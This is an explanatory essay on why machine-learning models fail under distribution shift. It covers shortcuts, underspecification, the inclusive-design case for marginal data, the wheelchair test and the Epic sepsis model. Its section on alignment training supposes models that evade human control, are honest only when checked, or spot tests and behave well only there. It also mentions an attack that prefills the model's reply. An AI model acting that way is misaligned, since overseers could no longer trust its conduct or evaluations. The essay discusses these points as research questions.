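# Why machine learning systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and whether diverse training data helps

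## Why trained models fail on inputs unlike their training data

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build software that tells cows from camels, a developer collects and labels photographs, then has a computer adjust the settings of a mathematical function, called a model, until its outputs match the labels. Image recognition systems, medical screening tools and the language models behind chatbots are all built this way. Such models often do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and much worse on inputs that don't. One common proposal is to train on more varied data that includes more unusual cases. The failures have more than one cause, and whether varied data helps depends on the cause.

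### Fitting a model and testing it

Fitting starts from n examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and from a loss function, which assigns a number to how wrong an output is. Training searches for the model f with the smallest average loss over the examples:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. Because the error is averaged, if one kind of input makes up a thousandth of the examples, a model can get every input of that kind wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

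The training distribution is the range of inputs the training examples come from, together with how often each kind appears. Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of the data and measuring accuracy on it. Because the split is random, the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a high score is good evidence of accuracy on future inputs from that distribution but no evidence about any other. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents come from the training distribution, but requests from ordinary users, with colloquial phrasing and sentences of other lengths, are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they differ from the training data in a way that matters to the task. A difference between the training distribution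 and the inputs a model later receives is called a distribution shift.

No model can withstand every shift in its inputs. Arjovsky points out that if later inputs can be arbitrary, nothing in the training data has to carry over to them. So one has to ask how later inputs are likely to differ.

### Three kinds of shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. Such a change can happen in three basic ways.

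The inputs can change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair is still a chair, but the classifier may fail to recognise it.

How often each answer is correct can change between training and use. Suppose a model learns to read chest X-rays in a hospital where one patient in three has pneumonia, and is then used in a clinic where one in fifty has it. The disease looks the same in both places. But a model that leans towards "pneumonia" in doubtful cases, which was sensible in the hospital, will raise far too many false alarms in the clinic.

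The same input can also call for a different answer than it did in training. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, shows this with a model that learns to predict income from Californian census records and is then applied to records from Puerto Rico. The model's inputs do not include the language a person speaks, and the two places have different official languages, so two people with identical records can have quite different income prospects.

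More varied inputs alone cannot correct errors that arise because the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed. A model gives one output per input, so if identical records have different right answers in California and Puerto Rico, its output will be wrong in at least one of them, no matter how varied the Californians in the training data are. In Namkoong's example, adding language as an input variable improved the predictions. The other remedy Namkoong lists is labelled data from the target population.

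Namkoong reports that among 169 pairs of training and target populations where accuracy dropped significantly, a changed relation between inputs and labels was the main cause in 80%. Those data were tables of facts about people, and the figure should not be applied to photographs, where the label depends on what is visible in the picture and the problem is usually changed inputs.

Varied training data is most clearly useful when the inputs change. Namkoong describes a method for separating the drop in performance on inputs common to both the training population and the new one from the drop on inputs the training data lacked. When a model fitted only to people aged 25 or under predicted employment for the general population, the method attributed the drop to new kinds of examples, such as older people. The remedy is to collect and label more of these examples.

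### Shortcuts

A model still works on changed inputs if the features it relies on still predict the right answer. Often it relies on a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network, the layered kind of model behind most current systems, to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the positions varied, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on location,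 shape or white pixel count all do well on any test set split off from the training images, so no such test can show which rule a network uses.

Geirhos and colleagues also recount the case of a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was at that hospital.

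Simply collecting more data does not remove such features, because many of them reflect real regularities. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a collection a hundred times larger will still mostly show them there.

Language models also take shortcuts, such as using sentence structure as a partial substitute for meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, on about 21,600 factual statements. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or the country a place is in, always had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of statements correctly when they used the usual pattern for that type of fact, but 40% when they used another type's pattern. With the usual pattern, its accuracy was still 93% after key words were replaced with their antonyms, which should have destroyed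 the meaning. In one example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the models gave the expected answer to scrambled prompts of this kind only 13% to 24% of the time.

### A worked example

The field's standard example is cows and camels. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes it with 95% of cows on grass and 95% of camels on sand. In those proportions, a set of 500 photographs of each animal would include 475 cows on grass and 25 on sand, and 475 camels on sand and 25 on grass.

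Suppose training can arrive at one of two rules. The background rule labels a photograph "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it shows sand, and gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right. The shape rule, which is the one we want, uses the animal's shape, but gets only 930 right because some animals are half hidden or far away. Minimising average error therefore leads to the background rule, since it gets 20 more photographs right. The background rule also scores higher in a test on photographs from the same collection, with 95% against 93%.

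If every photograph shows either a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the background rule gets all of them wrong, while the shape rule still gets 93% right.

A bigger collection would not have prevented this, since ten times as many photographs in the same proportions give the same percentages. Which rule scores higher depends on m, the share of photographs in which animal and background do not match. The background rule scores 1 − m and the shape rule scores 0.93 whatever m is, so the shape rule scores higher once m exceeds 0.07.

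| Share of mismatched photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the original collection) | 95% | 93% |
| 7% | 93% | 93% |
| 10% | 90% | 93% |
| 100% | 0% | 93% |

The original collection has 50 mismatched photographs. A mismatched photograph, such as one of a cow on sand, is a marginal case, which is an input that is rare in the training distribution and far from its typical examples. Marginal cases can help by making the shortcut produce more errors than the real feature does. In this collection, replacing 21 ordinary photographs with mismatched ones is enough to switch the model from the shortcut to the real feature.

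Arjovsky reports an experiment with the same structure, in which networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels, so that the shape of a digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training group and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test images. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. A network that saw only greyscale images scored about 73% on both. Colour was the better predictor in training by design, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show how often natural data look like this.

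In natural photographs, the animal should predict the label better than the background does, because people label the photographs by looking at the animal. Arjovsky argues that a model with unlimited capacity, and unlimited data covering every background, would ignore the background. Real models have a great deal of capacity but limited data, which complicates this argument.

### How a large network can keep the shortcut anyway

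Modern networks often have more adjustable settings than training examples. Such a network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the photographs that the rule gets wrong, so training error no longer separates the two. In the cow example, the background rule leaves 50 photographs to memorise and the shape rule leaves 70. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that training then tends towards the solution that requires less memorising, which here is again the background rule.

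Sagawa and colleagues ran experiments on two image collections, each with a known shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with being female in the data. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. The researchers used a standard remedy, giving rare combinations such as blond men extra weight in the average training loss. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the images in the group where it did worst. Networks large enough to reach zero training error misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, although their average accuracy was better.

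The cow example shows why the extra weight failed. Counting each mismatched photograph twenty times still leaves only 50 to memorise. Deleting matched photographs does change how the two rules compare. If only 50 matched photographs are kept alongside the 50 mismatched ones, a network using the background rule must memorise 50 of the 100, while one using the shape rule must memorise about seven. When Sagawa and colleagues cut all groups down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA, a large network's error on the worst group fell to 15.1%. In simulations with a fixed number of examples, the harm from large models also shrank as the share of exceptions grew, and disappeared at an even split. Adding new, distinct marginal cases should therefore help a large network more than putting extra weight on the few already in its training data.

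Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) report a less encouraging result in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. In their simulated images of cows and camels, the animal predicts the label perfectly and the background only 90% of the time, but the background is easier to learn. When the images had no individual noise, the model learned the background first, then learned the animal once the background could not reduce its error further. When each image had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. This brought its training error to zero, so training no longer pushed it to learn the animal. For a simple linear model, they prove that this can happen with any majority above 50.1%, provided the shortcut is prominent enough and there is enough noise. Under those conditions, passing the 7% mark would not help.

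Networks trained on Waterbirds behave somewhere in between. In the run that You and colleagues examined, accuracy on landbirds over land was about 97% in both training and testing. On landbirds over water it was 48% in training and 36% in testing, a gap consistent with memorisation. Switching off two or three of the network's internal units changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on the rare combinations and by about two at most on the common ones. The network had memorised some of the rare training examples and got the rest wrong, which lowered its average accuracy only slightly.

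### Underspecification

In the cow example, the shortcut predicted the training labels better than the real feature did. In other cases, the two predict the labels equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A developer can tell the two situations apart by retraining the model. If the shortcut predicts better, every retrained copy should fail in the same way. If the procedure is underspecified, the copies behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and which one the developer gets depends on accidents such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting settings and the order of the data.

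D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary images, so the size of the effect depends on how the new images differ from the training images. The researchers also trained ten near-identical models to screen photographs of the retina, and these gave similar results with familiar cameras but diverged on a type of camera absent from the training data.

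Yang and Park (2026) found a larger spread in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small networks on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, again changing only the seed. They then trained each network further to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on angles that mixed cities from both groups. After the initial training, the networks' losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed angles ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%, while the median network scored 89% on the kind of angle it was trained on.

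The same model can generalize differently at different points in its training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved snapshots of language models on questions where a superficial pattern and the real task give different answers. In one test, the sample problems have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. OLMo3-32B, a large open model, scored 81% on this test at one snapshot, 0% a little later and 81.7% a little after that, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed steady.

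Some evidence points the other way. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty training runs of small language models and found them highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that language models further trained on one task often did well across a range of out-of-distribution test sets. Performance on those sets fluctuated unpredictably during training for one model family but not for another. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues chose questions on which a shallow rule and a sound one give different answers, whereas on most test sets the two usually agree.

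Similar scores on familiar inputs can also hide differences between models that aren't due to chance. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), eight models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments scored almost the same on familiar experiments. Their scores differed widely on eighteen new experiments, where the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

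Changing the training data corrects a shortcut more easily when the shortcut fits the existing examples only as well as the intended rule than when it fits them better. Adding examples on which all the candidate rules agree doesn't help the network choose between them. Even one example on which they disagree, such as a star in the moons' corner, counts against the shortcut, though a large network may still memorise a handful of such examples.

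### What "diverse data" can mean

"Data diversity" can mean at least three things, and a study of one is weak evidence about the others. It can mean variety of categories, such as goats, horses and llamas in addition to cows and camels. It can mean variety of domains or contexts, where a domain is a group of data that share a source or style, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's records. It can also mean a larger share of rare cases, such as cows on sand, or wheelchair users in a driving dataset full of people on foot.

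Different kinds of added data affect a shortcut differently. Adding photographs of horses on grass means that grass no longer identifies a cow, but it still separates cows from camels. The background rule does no better than chance on photographs taken in snow or in barns, so it gets half of them wrong on average. In the worked example, it takes 41 such replacements to switch the choice to the shape rule, compared with 21 mismatched photographs.

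Variety in the training data also has to weaken the link between the shortcut and the answer. The coloured digits came from two training groups with different strengths of correlation, but the network still used colour because it was a good guide in both. The statements that Shaib and colleagues used had many sentence patterns, but each pattern belonged to one type of fact, so the shortcut still worked. They therefore recommend varying sentence structure within each subject area. Timing may matter too. When Yang and Park kept American and other cities apart throughout the initial training, later training on statements that mixed the two did not produce a single network that could relate them. Their experiment used a small artificial world, but it gives some reason to doubt that variety added late helps as much as variety present from the start.

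### What counts as an ethical AI system

The term "ethical AI" covers two kinds of system. One kind takes a description of an act and outputs a moral judgement such as "wrong" or "acceptable", having been trained on examples that people labelled. The cow example applies almost directly to these models. If most training stories containing the word "kill" describe wrongs, a model can use the word as a shortcut and may then misjudge killing a tumour, just as an image classifier may fail to recognise a cow on sand. The right label for the same input may also differ between societies, because people in each may judge the same act differently. Adding more stories labelled by people in one society will not teach a model the other society's judgements.

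The other kind is the language model after alignment training, the stages meant to give it the values and conduct its developer intends. The output that matters here is the model's conduct, which includes what it refuses, what it helps with and what it does when it can use tools. Liu and colleagues note that such models still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift, despite substantial research on alignment. Underspecification also affects these models. Wen and colleagues took two snapshots from one model's initial training and gave both the same further training, including the same 1,000 safety examples. One of the resulting models scored 53% for robustness against an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the other scored 21%. Wen and colleagues had picked the snapshots for their contrasting results on the pattern tests, so a gap that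 wide is not typical.

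## The argument for giving rare and marginal cases more weight

In the cow example, 21 photographs of animals in unlikely places were enough to make the shape rule win. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, makes a much larger claim for unusual cases in *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning that she gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. She argues that designing systems to account for people at the edge of the data makes them work better for those people and also cope better with new situations.

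### From a scatterplot to a claim about robustness

In *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design*, Treviranus (2018) describes a graph with one axis for every way in which people's needs differ and one point for each person. The points would form a starburst, with about 80% of them in the middle fifth of the space and the other 20% scattered over the rest. Points in the middle are close together, so those people need similar things. Points nearer the edge are further from one another as well as from the middle. Treviranus writes that disabled people are even more diverse than the people who can use standard designs.

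The percentages are a rule of thumb rather than measurements. They come from the 80/20 rule, which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's observation that a fifth of the population owned four fifths of the land in Italy. Still, they show roughly how sparse the data become towards the edge. If 80% of people share a fifth of the space and 20% share the rest, the middle is 16 times as dense as the edge, so a person at the edge has about a sixteenth as many close neighbours for a model to learn from.

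Predictions, on this account, are highly accurate for people in the middle, less accurate further out and wrong at the edge. This is partly because training minimises average error, which errors on rare inputs barely raise. Data cleaning can make the problem worse, because analysts routinely remove outlying records as noise and people with disabilities are often the outliers, as Treviranus (2017) points out in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* Even people whose data are kept may get unreliable results. According to OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), which Treviranus helped to prepare, training gives a model a simplified picture that fits common features better than uncommon ones.

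*Centering the Margins* (2023) measured this pattern in models that rate the toxicity of text. It used outlier detection, a statistical method for finding atypical records, to identify text about people whose demographic attributes are far from the norm. The models did consistently worse on this text, with a mean squared error up to 70.4% higher. Because that measure squares each error, the typical error was at most about 31% larger. Accuracy therefore falls towards the edge in this task, but "wrong at the edge" overstates the drop. Outlier detection also frequently revealed greater harms, affecting more people, than the usual comparison of demographic groups. This supports Treviranus's view that fixed groups miss many people who share little except their distance from the average.

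Finally, Treviranus claims that systems that value rare and marginal cases are robust, in that they adapt to change, respond to the unexpected, detect risk and transfer to new contexts. She explains her reasoning most clearly in an interview, Neill (2019), *Design in Three Dimensions*. She argues that a product built for everyone has more room to adapt, while one built only for the majority needs repeated changes as the majority's own needs shift, so its costs rise and it wears out early.

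That is a point about design, where a team talks to users and revises a product. It carries over to machine learning only if a model trained on some rare cases does better on other rare cases. The starburst gives a reason to doubt this, since points at the edge are far from one another. It held in the cow example because photographs with little else in common, such as a cow on sand and a cow in a car park, were all evidence against the same shortcut, using grass to identify cows. Rare cases that break different rules would not help one another in this way.

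Treviranus's 2017 article lists similar benefits, including tolerance of noise, but cites only her own 2014 paper on the web and economic inclusion for them. The article also announced a "race to the edge", a set of secret tests of how well machine learning systems handle unusual requests, and said the results would be made public. *We Count* mentions no results from these tests.

### The wheelchair test

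Treviranus traces her alarm to her tests of models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. In 2015 she gave the models a scenario based on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, on a path that looks erratic. Every model directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have run her friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models were more mature and had been trained on more data about wheelchair users in intersections. When she returned, the newer models, trained on a great deal of such data, again directed the vehicle to drive on, with greater confidence.

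Her explanation is that the models had learned from the data that people in wheelchairs move forward. Someone who crosses a road backwards in a wheelchair faces the curb she has just left. A model that predicts wheelchairs will go the way they face would predict that she will roll back to that curb and leave the lane clear. People make a similar mistake. The 2017 article describes passers-by who grab the friend's wheelchair, turn it around and push it back onto the sidewalk.

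More data can make such an error worse, as Laplace's rule of succession illustrates. If all n wheelchair users seen so far moved forward, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. That is 92% after 10 examples and 99.9% after 1,000. Driving models do not use this formula, but any method that learns from frequencies will tend to grow more confident in the same way. Collecting examples at random does not reliably help either. If one wheelchair user in a thousand travels backwards, a random sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

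The developers had increased the share of a rare category, but the models still lacked examples of the different ways wheelchair users move. Footage of people rolling forward fits both the wrong rule and a better one, such as predicting movement from the motion of the wheels and feet, so adding more of it cannot favour the better rule.

Treviranus names no models or developers in describing the episode and gives no figures, so nobody else can repeat the test. DREDF, an American disability-rights organisation, calls the episode anecdotal evidence and describes the failure differently, saying that the system did not recognise the friend as a person at all. More pictures of wheelchair users might well correct that kind of failure, but they would not correct a wrong prediction about which way she will move.

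Other accounts leave out the test. The 2017 article calls the friend Adam and treats misunderstanding by machines as a likely future problem. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-authored, mentions a workshop participant's friend who travels this way in its discussion of autonomous vehicles. Treviranus's slides for Funktionsrätt Sverige's *Artificial intelligence that does not discriminate* call the friend Alice. The changes of name may simply protect someone's privacy, and the passages are too short for the omission to count for much, but they add no independent support.

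Even a fully documented case report could show only that a failure is possible and that the developers were wrong to assume more data on wheelchair users would be enough. It could not show how common the failure is, or that the added data caused the rise in confidence, because the models may have changed in other ways between the two tests. To test the data's effect, a developer would have to train copies of one model on equal amounts of wheelchair footage, some on varied movement and others only on forward movement, and compare them. Treviranus also reports no model that was trained on varied wheelchair users and stopped for her friend, so her case is evidence against one way of adding data but does not test whether more varied data would help.

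### The "lawnmower of justice"

Treviranus's own remedy, which she calls the "lawnmower of justice", changes how often each kind of case appears in the data. It cuts the top off the bell curve of how many people fall at each distance from the average. Being like everyone else then brings no advantage, and the model has to learn from people at the edges too.

She does not say how far to cut the curve down, but an example shows the effect. In a collection of 10,000 records that follow a bell curve on a single measure, about 455 lie more than two standard deviations from the average. Cutting the curve down to its height at that distance, by randomly deleting records wherever it is higher, leaves about 2,160 records in the middle and the same 455 at the edges. The share at the edges rises from 4.6% to 17.4%, but the collection loses almost three quarters of its records.

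Treviranus describes the lawnmower as "a very early model" and gives no measurements, and none appear to have been published. The most similar experiment with published results is Sagawa and colleagues' work on portraits, in which cutting every group to the size of the smallest helped a large network. That experiment relied on knowing which group each portrait belonged to. The lawnmower removes data according to its distance from the average, so it needs no group labels, which suits people who fit no fixed group. But corrupted and mislabelled records are often outliers too, so the lawnmower would also increase their share of the data.

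Mowing also adds nothing new. If no record shows a wheelchair moving backwards, deleting ordinary pedestrians will not produce one.

### Errors without a pattern

A developer who wants to add rare cases has to know which ones to add. In *Outlier bias*, Shiloh Deitz of Rutgers University gives a reason to think this is hard. She used two models to find curb ramps, the short slopes that let wheelchairs get from the sidewalk to the road, in nine US urban areas. The better model was 88% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied with context, and Deitz could predict only some of that variation.

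Deitz calls the unpredictable part outlier bias. Bias researchers usually look for systematic error, such as worse results for one group, but outlier bias is non-systematic. Deitz attributes it to AI's inability to handle nuance, context and exceptions. If all errors depended on how far a case was from the average, a developer could find where the data was sparse and add more. Errors without a pattern don't show a developer what to add. Deitz proposes describing individual errors closely, which she calls slow, tedious and subjective work. The 88% figure doesn't show whether adding unusual ramps to the training data would have helped.

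Detecting curb ramps reliably was still an open problem when O'Meara, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published *RampNet*. To build a large dataset, they used governments' lists of ramp locations to label street-level images automatically, then trained a detector on those images. This removes much of the labelling work, but it will help with unusual ramps only if the lists and images include enough of them.

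The *Trust Meter* specification is more cautious about data than *We Count*. OCAD University calls inclusive data necessary but not sufficient, because it is hard to confirm that a complex model trained on such data has learned to handle underrepresented groups well. Full coverage may also be impossible, because attributes interact. Data about wheelchair users and data about people with impaired speech do not fully describe people who belong to both groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain almost nobody. Collecting the data also creates privacy risks. Treviranus notes that removing names does not protect highly unusual people, since their records can still identify them.

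So the specification also recommends comparing each new case with the training examples and sending unfamiliar ones to a human reviewer. A vehicle in an intersection can't wait for a reviewer and would have to slow down or stop instead. The check would have to measure how much a case differs from the training data. The model's own confidence wouldn't work as a warning, because the models in the wheelchair test were confident.

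### Fairness and performance

The argument combines a claim about fairness, that developers owe good service to people whose cases are rare or marginal, with a claim about performance, that serving them makes the system more robust for everyone. Treviranus makes both claims. In Neill's interview she separates "civic reasons" for including everyone from "business reasons", and in the 2018 essay she rejects charity as a motive and appeals to "enlightened self-interest".

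Giving rare cases more weight can be fair even if the majority loses a little accuracy. Suppose that the extra weight raises accuracy from 60% to 70% for the 5% of people whose cases are rare or marginal, and lowers it from 99% to 98% for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls from 97.05% to 96.6%. That may well be a good trade, especially if errors on the rare cases mean collisions. To find out whether the system would also do better on kinds of input that nobody has collected, it would have to be tested on such inputs.

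A system can also learn to treat someone fairly without becoming more robust. A large network might memorise footage of Treviranus's friend and stop for her every time, but still drive into the next person who moves in an unexpected way.

Justifying fairness by its benefits to performance is also risky for the people concerned. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) describes what the historian Mara Mills calls an "assistive pretext". A developer justifies a technology by its use to disabled people, presents it as a forerunner of something for the general public, and may then drop the original users for a larger market. The report's classic example of a technology with this kind of history is the curb ramp. If the only reason to serve wheelchair users is that everyone else benefits, there is no reason to keep serving them once that benefit ends.

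The fairness claim has influenced policy more than the performance claim has. Treviranus chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard, *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025- Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and the *Trust Meter* specification offers guidance on following it. The performance claim matters more to a developer who mainly worries about how a model will behave in situations nobody foresaw.

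### Edge cases in alignment training

That worry leads some people who work on alignment to propose the same remedy for language models. Alignment training may include many everyday requests but very few of the most serious decisions, such as whether to evade human control when the chance arises. If good conduct on small tasks does not carry over to these decisions, developers could train models on them directly. Even a small share of such cases might help, with little harm to the rest of training.

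Proponents want training data to include new types of decision, which would extend the range that training covers, and new contexts for the same decision. Varying the wording, length and surrounding details would make it harder for a model to tie good conduct to a surface feature. The wheelchair case suggests why adding more examples would not be enough by itself. Ten thousand examples of honesty in which someone could easily check the answer fit the rule "be honest" and the rule "be honest when someone can check" equally well. To separate the two rules, developers need examples in which nobody seems able to check the answer, although the grader always can.

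Critics object that staged dilemmas look artificial, so a capable model may detect that they are tests and learn to behave well in tests. Its scores would then improve without any improvement in its conduct elsewhere. More realistic and varied contexts should make the staging harder to detect, but it is unclear how much harder.

It is also unclear where the edge lies. One can list the ways a wheelchair moves, but there is no agreed measure of how far one written situation is from another, or in which direction. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, and spaces with that many dimensions are very hard to fill with examples. Widening the range of training by 10% in each of just 100 independent directions multiplies its volume by about 13,800, so the same number of examples would be spread that much more thinly. The proposal therefore works only if the directions that matter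 are few and abstract, such as honesty or harm, and the model already represents them.

Another objection is that anyone who can generate many unusual dilemmas with sound answers already has a process for making sound decisions, and could use it directly. Proponents answer that training takes fewer resources than running the process every time, and that a model may be less likely to depart from trained habits than from instructions. But the generated answers may contain only the obvious lessons of human writing, which are least useful in hard cases.

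Parts of a model's training can also conflict. If most of the training has taught the model to pursue one goal, a few added examples in which it concludes that it has a different goal may lose their effect once it reasons carefully about the conflict.

Testing whether broader training has worked may be the hardest part. Developers need scenarios that involve serious decisions, differ from everything in the training data, and don't seem like tests to the model. Once they add such a scenario to the training data, they can no longer use it to test the model.

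## Failures observed in systems in use

Hospitals and road-safety regulators have documented some failures in much more detail than the wheelchair test, enough to examine what caused them and, in a few cases, whether more data helped. Chatbot developers have published much less about their systems' failures.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

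Researchers test a sepsis prediction model by external validation, which uses data from patients its developer did not use. They usually measure the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm setting their hospital used, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the model have found AUCs from 0.47,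 slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely cause was the model's use of antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score partly repeated a suspicion already in the record. This shortcut predicts sepsis well in past records, but it gives little early warning, and how well it works depends on how quickly each hospital's doctors prescribe.

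Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different kind of model, addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, with the old version still running in the background. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

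Both versions scored the same patients, so a change in the patients cannot explain the improvement. It could have come from the new kind of model, the new inputs or the local data. All four health systems had adjusted the model before they switched it on, so the researchers could not say how well it would have worked without local data. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

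The new version also behaved differently between sites. In the table, each site's alarm threshold is the score needed to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that triggers the alarm | AUC | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
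| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's alarm setting. Michigan has to set its alarm at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer at Emory's setting of 37. The last two rows show that the share of alarms that are false also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth's alarm went off for a smaller share of patients without sepsis than Emory's did, but a larger share of its alarms were false because sepsis was only about half as common there.

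Some of the variation probably has little to do with how well the model generalizes. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where more of the sepsis began after the patient had left the emergency department. Earlier research had found such sepsis harder to predict. Accuracy may therefore drop at a new site because its patients are difficult for any model, including one trained there.

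The AUC also leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If the excluded cases are counted as missed, an alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference comes from how fast each hospital runs its blood tests, which more varied training data would not change.

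### Whether fairness carries over

Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences except those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. This finding came from one hospital, and others may get different results.

Suppose an alarm catches 90% of sepsis cases that begin before admission and 60% of those that begin later, whatever the patient's age. In one hospital, half the cases in each age group begin late, so the alarm catches 75% of cases among both older and younger patients. In another hospital, 80% of older patients' cases begin late but only 20% of younger patients' cases do. There, the same alarm catches 66% of cases among older patients and 84% among younger ones, a gap that a check at the first hospital would not have found.

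Adding more older patients to the training data would help only if many of them had sepsis that began late. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, that whether a remedy works depends strongly on the structure of the shift, which they propose finding with conditional independence tests. For example, a developer might check whether the records of patients with the same diagnosis differ between two hospitals. If they don't, the hospitals may differ only in how common each diagnosis is, and the developer can correct for that without collecting new kinds of case. If they do differ, something else has changed, such as the equipment or the severity of the illness.

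Schrouff and colleagues applied their approach to two medical problems and found that some real shifts were more complex than researchers often assume, because several parts of the data can change together between clinics. A remedy designed for only one change, such as in patients' age, may therefore leave much of the unfairness in place.

### When a second hospital's data makes things worse

When a model does badly at a new hospital, adding that hospital's data to the training set can reduce accuracy for the worst-served group, even though it increases the variety of domains and makes the training data more like the patients the model will meet. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on two hospitals' data had lower accuracy for its worst-served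 group, across both hospitals, than a model trained on one hospital's data.

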